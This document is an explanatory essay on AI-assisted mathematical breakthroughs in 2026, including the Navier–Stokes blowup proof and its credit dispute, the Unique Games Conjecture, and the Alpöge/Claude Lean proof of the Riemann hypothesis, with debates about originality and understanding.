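OpenAI's proofs for Navier–Stokes and the Unique Games Conjecture are both new results, but people had done much more of the groundwork for Navier–Stokes. Several mathematicians were already making rapid progress on that Millennium Prize problem when OpenAI's AI agents solved it in September 2026. By contrast, hardly anyone was looking for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture when an OpenAI model disproved it in May. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, and a specialist who had worked on that problem for years said the proof uses a completely new construction.

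### What the agents proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that cannot be compressed:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. In statements A and B, there is no outside force and smooth motion stays smooth for ever. In statements C and D, smooth motion can break down, and an outside force is allowed if it is also smooth.

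OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem on 8 September. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. Within a finite time, the speed near one point grows without bound, although the fluid's total energy stays bounded. GPT-6 Astra then wrote the proof in Lean.

Any flow satisfies the equation if one defines the force as whatever makes the two sides balance. As OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, the hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth. The agents' flow is a vortex with a shrinking core. Whenever the time left before the breakdown falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times narrower and its characteristic speed rises a little more than 100-fold. The core's volume shrinks about a million-fold, so its kinetic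 energy falls to little more than 1% of its previous value.

It would take an infinite force to hold the vortex together in the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside. The agents therefore added rapidly oscillating pulses to the ring. The shear of the vortex amplifies the pulses, and the momentum they carry replaces the infinite part of the force.

The outside force, f, matters a great deal in this proof, although Scientific American reports that most experts write the problem without it because they assumed it would make no difference. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) shows that, within certain bounds, flows with the same general shape stay smooth if the force is analytic, a stricter condition under which its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. Tao notes in *Unforced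 Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, relying heavily on AI, had proved that a fluid can also break down with no outside force.

### The route that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa opened

The mathematician Diego Córdoba says that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the change to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions, and similar computer methods came to dominate the field. Córdoba's doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead worked without computers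 in his 2021 dissertation, and he and Córdoba used the force that others had ignored.

*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy. It starts with a smooth flow and the force that produces it, then adds a small ripple of much higher frequency. The existing flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates shortly before the breakdown. The ripple does not satisfy the equation exactly, so the force needs a small correction. The result becomes the starting point for a still finer ripple, and the process repeats infinitely many times. Martínez-Zoroa calls this an "infinite cascade".

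An invented example shows why the total force tends to be rough. Suppose the ripple at stage k has frequency 10^k and the force needs a correction of size 1/100^k. These corrections have a finite sum. Differentiating multiplies each one by its frequency, giving terms of size 1/10^k, whose sum is still finite. Differentiating again makes every term about 1, so the sum no longer converges. For the force to be smooth, the corrections must shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows.

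By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved a breakdown for a version of the Euler equations under a rough force. With Fan Zheng, they also proved one for a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker viscosity. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the programme, using language models to work through the possibilities. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a breakdown of the Euler equations under a smooth force. In a companion paper on fluid in porous material, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu say in the first sentence that they adapted the techniques of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

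Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that their variant was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes and that the remaining goals looked feasible in the near future. So the agents solved a problem that people using AI would probably have solved soon anyway.

### The dispute over credit

Much of the dispute turns on a few weeks in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
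| 22 August | They have a proof that Lean accepts |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its agents to work |
| 5 September | The agents finish their Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Lean accepts that proof, and OpenAI speaks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, earlier than they had planned |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

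By OpenAI's account, staff tried an unreleased model on every open Millennium problem and gave all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents first proved, in about 50 hours, that the Euler equations can break down without any force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof, and passed the most useful insights between groups. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff's role to that of a bumblebee cross-pollinating the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

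Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that it had given its model only the problem statement, and that he learned of the team's size and the preliminary work on easier problems only as they talked. He found it suspicious that OpenAI had used an outside force, because hardly anyone else was taking that route. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. He says he got no answer when he asked whether the new model had trained on those sessions. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone of it. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted a paper on the result that left out Alpöge, who works for a competitor, as an author.

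OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. It says it contacted them because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes and wanted to recognise their priority, and it acknowledges that they were first with the forced Euler result. It says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Smithsonian magazine quotes a firmer claim that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit and apologises for one remark. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

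The agents could have thought of using a force without seeing any private drafts. Statements C and D are part of the official problem, and the agents could search a stored copy of the internet, where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were freely available. Their use of a force is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

The rumour did help OpenAI, because it suggested that the problem was within reach. In Gowers's terms, OpenAI had a hint before it began. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) makes the same point by comparison with P versus NP, another Millennium problem. Nobody has a promising approach to P versus NP, the commenter argues, so a company would not know where to direct its agents.

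### Which ideas came from where

The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the Navier–Stokes solution a milestone but said it follows a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. One version of OpenAI's paper has 16 references, none to work by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. The version the society read does cite the strategy.

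Comparing OpenAI's construction with that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa shows more about how much came from earlier work than the references do. Both use a smooth outside force, and in both a large flow amplifies small oscillations on ever finer scales, so the overall strategy has a clear human precedent. But Tao points out that in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, the oscillations barely affect the larger flow. In OpenAI's proof, the oscillations, or pulses, have to affect it, because their momentum replaces the infinite part of the force. For this mechanism, one of the main ones in the proof, OpenAI cites a different precedent, Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi's work on the Euler equations.

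Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have examined the proof more closely than most. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote half of it in readable form, claiming no original contribution, and covered the rest in a second paper. They mention Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng only among related work. On 27 November they published a simpler proof. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, name two ideas of OpenAI's that they kept:

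- Five totals, such as the amount of fluid flowing along the axis, determine how a change near the axis affects the flow further out. A change that leaves all five as they were stays local, so one can repair the vortex in one place without spoiling it elsewhere.
- Two families of pulses can together supply the missing momentum. Suppose one family carries rotational and axial momentum in the ratio 3 to 1 and the other in the ratio 1 to 3. Equal parts of both supply equal amounts of each kind. No mixture supplies a ratio of 4 to 1, since that would take a negative amount of the second family, so the vortex must be shaped to need only ratios that the pulses can provide.

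They replaced much of the rest, including an infinite series of corrections. Their work is the best evidence that the proof contains usable ideas beyond the strategy already described in earlier work. Eleven weeks earlier, on 22 September, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quoted James Maynard of Oxford as saying it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

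Tao wrote on 3 September, before either announcement, that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. The problem has little direct practical use, since engineers already know what their simulations of fluids can and cannot do. He values it mainly for the mathematics people develop while trying to solve it.

### What the Unique Games Conjecture says

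A puzzle has a set of dials, each with the same number of positions, and a list of rules that each link two dials. Once either dial is set, the rule allows exactly one position for the other. With five positions, for example, three rules might put dial B one step ahead of dial A, C one step ahead of B, and A one step ahead of C. Any two of these rules can hold together, but not all three, because following them round the loop moves three steps and returning to the starting position takes five.

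A computer can easily check whether every rule in a list can hold at once. Setting one dial determines every dial linked to it, so the computer only has to try each starting position. In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard if even a tiny share of the rules may fail. Specifically, he conjectured that for any small ε, given dials with enough positions, it is NP-hard to distinguish a list in which at least 1 − ε of the rules can hold together from one in which at most ε can. With ε = 0.01, for example, the task is to distinguish a list in which at least 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means that a fast method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

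The conjecture matters because it implies limits on what fast methods can achieve. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but a fast method from 1995 always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split. Researchers later proved that, if Khot's conjecture was true, no fast method could guarantee 88% unless all those other hard problems had fast solutions too. They proved similar limits for many other optimisation problems. Those theorems depended on the unproved conjecture for about two decades, until OpenAI released a proof of it on 6 October, with a version in Lean.

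### "A completely new construction"

In *The Mathocalypse*, an October 2026 blog post, Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof's construction was completely new. In a proof of this kind, the construction is usually a recipe that turns every case of a problem already known to be hard into a list of rules like those for the dials. Designing the recipe takes most of the invention, so her verdict concerns the central part of the proof.

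Moshkovitz is well placed to judge because she has spent years on the problem and knows the constructions that others tried. She could less easily rule out a precedent in a distant field. Aaronson, who reported her verdict, is her husband, so his report is probably accurate but isn't an independent judgment. She also gave the verdict in the month of the release, which makes it more provisional. Lean can verify immediately that a construction works, but working out why it works and what else it could prove takes longer. Lei and Ren needed eleven weeks to reduce the Navier–Stokes proof to two ideas and a simpler argument.

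If she is right, the proof belongs to the third grade of novelty, a new construction within a field's accepted rules. But people posed the question and had already proved the theorems that make the answer important.

### A problem that Yuen had left half solved

The dials and rules can also serve as a game for two players who cannot talk to each other. A referee asks each player for the position of one dial, and they win if their answers obey the rule. If their best chance of winning one round is 90%, their best chance of winning n rounds played at the same time can be higher than 0.9^n, because players who see all their questions at once can coordinate their mistakes. Ran Raz proved that for ordinary players the chance still falls exponentially as n grows.

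The computer scientist Henry Yuen spent a couple of years as a graduate student on the version in which the players share entangled quantum particles. In 2016 he proved that their chance of winning all n rounds falls at least as fast as some inverse power of n. After 100 rounds, 1/n is 1%, while an exponential such as 0.9^n is about 0.003%. An OpenAI model proved in the summer of 2026 that the chance falls exponentially.

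In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that the proof starts where his paper left off and gets past the limits of his method with tricks that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other fields. He could not name a source for the tricks and asked for help from anyone who found the calculations familiar. He expected to be able to check the steps in an afternoon but did not understand why anyone would have tried this approach.

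The same release contained a new lower limit on the number of steps needed to compute the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a grid of numbers but without the minus signs. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, called it the result that excited him most. Two commenters disagreed, tracing the proof to methods that specialists had known for decades and noting that stronger limits already existed for similar quantities. One of them complained that the paper explained the old methods at length without proper credit, though he thought applying them to the permanent was non-trivial. Aaronson asked why, if the proof was so simple, the limit for such a famous problem had not improved in decades.

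After OpenAI announced its ten results, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five of them within a day, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Alpöge thought that only one of the five proofs used basically the same argument as OpenAI's. If both models had been repeating proofs from their training data, their arguments would probably have matched more often. However, people already knew that the problems were solvable when Alpöge ran his test.

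### One proof that experts have absorbed, and one old technique

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using an unreleased Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, a November article in The Quantum Insider, says that the startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run. The conjecture concerns simple (low-degree) formulas that turn a string of random bits into a number between 0 and 1. If the value of such a formula varies noticeably, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. The average of a million bits fits the conjecture because, although no single bit has much influence on it, the average hardly varies.

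When a quantum computer reads its input only a few times, a formula of this kind gives the probability of its answer. An ordinary computer can therefore look up the most influential bit, then the next, and soon predict the answer for most inputs. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

Aaronson, one of the two people who made the conjecture, reported that month that experts had gone through the proof and understood it. They can therefore assess its ideas directly, which Yuen could not yet do when he wrote about his problem. The ideas may still not be original, but experts who didn't understand the proof could search for precedents only by looking for similar notation.

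Elliptic curves provide evidence for the other side. The curve y² = x³ − 2, for example, passes through the point (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at a second point, and reflecting that point across the x-axis gives another solution, with x = 129/100. Repeating the procedure produces infinitely many solutions in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all such solutions, apart from a finite number. This curve has rank 1.

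Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The curves are new, and anyone can check the points on them, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November article in Quanta Magazine. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding another record curve cannot show that they do.

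### How far to trust a judgement of originality

A specialist tracing the origins of a proof usually looks for its most important step and asks where that step has appeared before. Some answers are easy to check, because anyone with the training can read, for example, the old papers on computing polynomials and see whether the proof about the permanent uses their method. A claim that the step is "completely new" is harder to check, because it means that the expert knows of no precedent, and a single forgotten paper could refute it. Several such papers turned up for the Erdős problems.

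Judging that a step was obvious is less reliable still, because almost any step looks easier once someone has taken it. Aaronson's reply to his critics suggests a partial remedy, asking how many capable people had tried and failed. Even that can mislead. Mowshowitz quotes a mathematician's joke that AI's results in other fields look like the end of mathematics, but in one's own field AI has merely beaten Dan, the only person who seriously tried the problem in the last decade.

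A specialist often has only the finished proof to judge from. With its ten August results, OpenAI released Lean files, a paper and a model's reconstruction of how each proof was developed. But Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI did not release the prompts or say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. It is also unclear how much experts would agree with one another. To test this, several experts could rate AI and human proofs without knowing which were which.

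### Patel changes his mind

On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind about AI timelines, and the pace of these results was a major reason. In 2023 he had wondered why models made no discoveries, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and the best AI researchers sooner.

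Mathematics is good evidence that progress can come suddenly, but it is an unusually favourable case, because Lean or a referee can check whether a model has succeeded. Most biology lacks this advantage, but Mowshowitz argues that much AI research has it, since a team that makes a program faster can measure the gain.

Patel's forecast for AI research does not require models to be very original. The Navier–Stokes agents followed an approach close to one that two people had spent years developing, and completed it in 88 hours. If AI could also complete half-finished ideas about how to build AI, it would speed up that research considerably, at least until those ideas ran out.

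## The Riemann hypothesis: a correct proof that people cannot yet follow

On 20 November 2026, a week after Patel announced his change of mind, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Computers confirmed within a day that the proof is correct. Two weeks later, mathematicians were still trying to understand it.

### What the hypothesis says

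There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A standard formula for estimating such counts gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture which implies that the formula's error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x. For primes up to a million, it implies an error below 550.

The conjecture itself concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

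and its extension to complex numbers. Riemann found that each zero of this function, meaning each s where its value is 0, adds a wave to the error in the prime count. The real part of the zero determines how fast the wave grows. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on have almost no effect. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2, so that each wave grows like √x. A single zero with real part 0.6 would produce errors of about x^0.6, and near x = 10^100 that is ten billion times √x.

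Computers had checked the first ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, and hardly any mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version, which concerns primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23, which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof itself, which is written entirely in Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

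Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November.

| What could go wrong | What the community did |
|---|---|
| The formal statement does not express the Riemann hypothesis | Used the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already examined |
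| The code does not run | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof exploits a bug in Lean | Several checking programs by different people, in different programming languages, accepted it |

Many AI answers to Erdős problems failed on the first of these points because they proved something Erdős had not meant. Here the formal statement came from Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Anyone writing in Lean can also declare a convenient statement to be an axiom, which Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists among the possible "cheats", but Rubinstein confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary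 set theory is sound.

A check of this kind establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the fundamental rules of logic, which few human-written proofs undergo. The check covers only the code, not any accompanying explanation. Torres describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match its written proof. Alpöge avoided that problem by not publishing a written proof.

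### The 250,000 pages

Alpöge said he had left out a written version because it would have been more than 250,000 pages of unreadable "slop". Many news reports repeated the number. A few days later he admitted that the number was a joke, though this did not affect the Lean proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. According to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), Alpöge had expected mathematicians to see the humour and apologised when they took him seriously.

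He also guessed that most of the material was unnecessary, and was soon proved right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems. According to Rubinstein, it is about 76,000 lines long in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. The compact edition is less than half a percent as long as the original and has passed the same kinds of check, so the original's 17 million lines are a very poor measure of how complicated the argument has to be.

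### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

The proof grew out of an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, about the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions.

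A polynomial has a repeated zero where both it and its derivative are zero. It is hard to find anything similar among the whole numbers, because nobody can differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in number theory. This led them to examine chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, in which each lift acts like a repeated zero. Alpöge was astonished when Claude suggested a chain of about √x lifts for primes up to x.

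Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of this part of number theory and that some of his description paraphrases Claude's summaries. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes. By this account, Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, and Claude supplied most of the technical argument, including the length of the chain.

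Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. But the evidence for who did what is mostly Alpöge's recollection and a timeline that Claude compiled. Anthropic employs him and sells Claude, so a record of the conversations would be better evidence than his praise.

David Holmes, a co-author of a declaration on AI and mathematics signed by thousands of mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine several roles. An author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it and could answer questions about it. Alpöge and Claude shared the work of coming up with the idea and writing the text, and Alpöge has taken responsibility for it. At the time of the release, nobody could fully answer questions about it.

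### A human draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had not planned to release it for another year. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready.

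The errors may be repairable, but as of late November nobody had confirmed the proof. If Masullo repairs the proof, it will not be the first of the hypothesis, but mathematicians could still learn more from it than they have from the first one.

### An answer without a reason

Alpöge's proof is a new result, because nobody had recorded a correct proof before. It has not yet taught mathematicians much about prime numbers. Buzzard said in The Register, as quoted by McBurnett, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's note did little to explain it. One expert told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". By contrast, mathematicians simplified the proof for the unit distance problem and used its main idea elsewhere within days.

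People had seldom needed to separate these two achievements because, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math*, until recently nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which mathematicians can grasp, share and build on, and they hold that a real solution has to satisfy both. They wrote this in September about Navier–Stokes, and compared an answer without an intelligible proof to 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

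They do not think intelligibility is enough either. An argument can convey a grand idea and still leave the theorem's truth uncertain. People can read Masullo's draft, for example, but cannot yet rely on it.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after Alpöge's announcement, De Toffoli and Duede added an argument about trust. In principle, anyone with enough training can go through a proof and see that the theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it. This is possible because people can understand proofs and pass them on.

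### Is the triumph empty?

Knowing that the hypothesis is true is already worth something, so "empty" goes too far. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Those results no longer need the "if". For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number is prime depends on the generalised hypothesis. It is now a theorem that about 106,000 trials always suffice for a 100-digit number, although other methods could already determine whether such a number is prime.

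The gain is smaller than the number of such results suggests, because nearly everyone already believed them. De Toffoli and Duede would also accept much of this reply. In *After Math* they call a Lean proof "a genuine and important contribution" that secures certainty, but they deny that certainty is enough for a solution. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) gives a practical reason for wanting more than certainty. People who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they are likely to ask for the wrong answers.

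The argument about trust is weaker. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, and dozens of people have. They can do this without trusting Alpöge, though they must still trust programs, much as an astronomer trusts a telescope. Cutts (2026) uses the same comparison in *AI is turning math into a science*, where she writes that mathematicians are used to being both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating the two.

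An explanation can also come later, as it did for equations of the fifth degree. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula solves them. Most mathematicians ignored the argument, which had a gap. Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824, and Galois then found the theory that explains it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. The first version of the Riemann proof may likewise be a poor guide to how well people will eventually understand the result. But one precedent cannot guarantee that the result has a simple explanation, and fewer people may look for one now that the problem is solved.

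Mathematicians have also accepted human proofs that hardly anyone can check in full. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up well over 10,000 journal pages. The proof that four colours are enough for any map relies on a computer to check more than a thousand cases. If these count as proofs, Alpöge's cannot be ruled out for being long or relying on a computer.

The Riemann proof still differs from the classification and the four-colour proof, because the part that people have found hardest to follow contains the main idea. For each part of the classification, at least one person understood the argument and could explain it to others. In the four-colour proof, people devised the strategy and left only the routine cases to the machine. De Toffoli and Duede are therefore right that something important is missing from the Riemann proof, but "unfinished" describes it better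 than "empty".

### From first proof to right proof

In August, Terence Tao warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. In the essay, he asks what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems. He starts with the goal of producing as many solutions as possible and repeatedly finds that this leaves something out, which leads him to five stages. The table shows how these stages apply to the Riemann proof.

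| Tao's stage | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generate a proof | Done |
| Verify it | Done within a day of release |
| Explain it clearly | Begun, with partial guides and a much shorter Lean version |
| Have other mathematicians digest it and use it | Barely begun |
| Work it into the standard theory | Not begun |

In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks. He considers this the most valuable stage and the one AI can speed up least. Solving a problem used to be a good sign that the later stages would follow, because the people who solved it had usually developed a technique they could teach. That sign is less reliable now that AI can produce verified proofs faster than people can absorb them.

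Even a fluent explanation may not be enough for people to follow a proof. Tao values the "natural friction" in human writing, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, because it shows readers where the difficulty lies. AI tends to present routine and difficult steps as equally easy. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge's proof is incomplete by that standard, and Alpöge himself calls it only a step towards understanding the argument and writing it up properly. On the day of its release, Tao expected that people would need some time to understand the proof, but noted that they could at least ask a human author about it.

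Progress on reading the proof has been quick. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. Number theory, including the chains of theta lifts, sets an upper limit on the error in a weighted count of primes. The limit is only slightly above √x, and it holds throughout certain stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Such stretches exist as far out as one likes.
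2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push the error over that limit somewhere in those stretches, so there can be no such zero.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line where the real part is 1/2. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well, so the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein has written a draft guide with help from three AI systems, which grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them, so readers still have to rely on the Lean files for those. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Many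 people evidently want to understand it, which makes a better explanation more likely.

### Measuring how widely the proof ranges

Mathematicians often say that AI proofs draw on more areas of mathematics than human ones do. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this with Claude's help. He compared five proofs written in Lean. AI had helped to find the proofs for the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, and people had found the other three, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

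Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then assigned each Lean file to a field by its name and the names of the results in it, and calculated two figures for each proof. The first is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if every step is in the same field and 12 if the steps are spread evenly over twelve. The second is the percentage of links that connect different fields, where a link means that one step uses another. The Riemann proof had the highest values for both, with 12 effective fields and 29% of links between fields.

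These figures only weakly support what mathematicians had said. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software produced the whole map. He sorted two of the proofs, Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes, more roughly than the others. The two measures also overlap, because a proof spread over more fields has more opportunities to link them. If links joined steps at random, a proof spread evenly over two fields would have 50% of its links between fields, and one spread evenly over twelve would have about 92%.

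The number of steps is also hard to interpret because it depends on what Mathlib already contains. A human author can cite a published theorem in one line, but in Lean somebody has to prove it unless the library includes it. Alpöge's files therefore contain much earlier human mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta Magazine, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Some of the breadth that Zador measured may also come from padding. Repeating the measurement on Sernau's shorter version would show how much of that breadth remains without most of the lines.

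### Did it need a new kind of mathematics?

In March 2026 Tao said mathematicians prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that solving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Williams (2026) quotes the remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and adds that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far seen no new type of mathematics in the proof. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than a person could.

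It is too early to be confident that the proof contains no new idea, because hardly anyone has followed the central part of the argument. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough to tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. The comparison with Deep Blue is also misleading if it suggests that searching was enough. Even with only ten options at each step, an argument of 100 steps has 10^100 possible paths, so Claude and Alpöge must have had good judgement about which ones to try.

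The parts of the proof that people have understood so far fit the second half of Tao's remark better. The proof appears to connect Stepanov's method with theta lifts, both of which existed long before it. If this connection turns out to be the main idea, the proof is recombination under the four grades of novelty, and it also matches Wolf's description of a link between unrelated fields. It would meet Wolf's full standard if it also opened up a new area of research.

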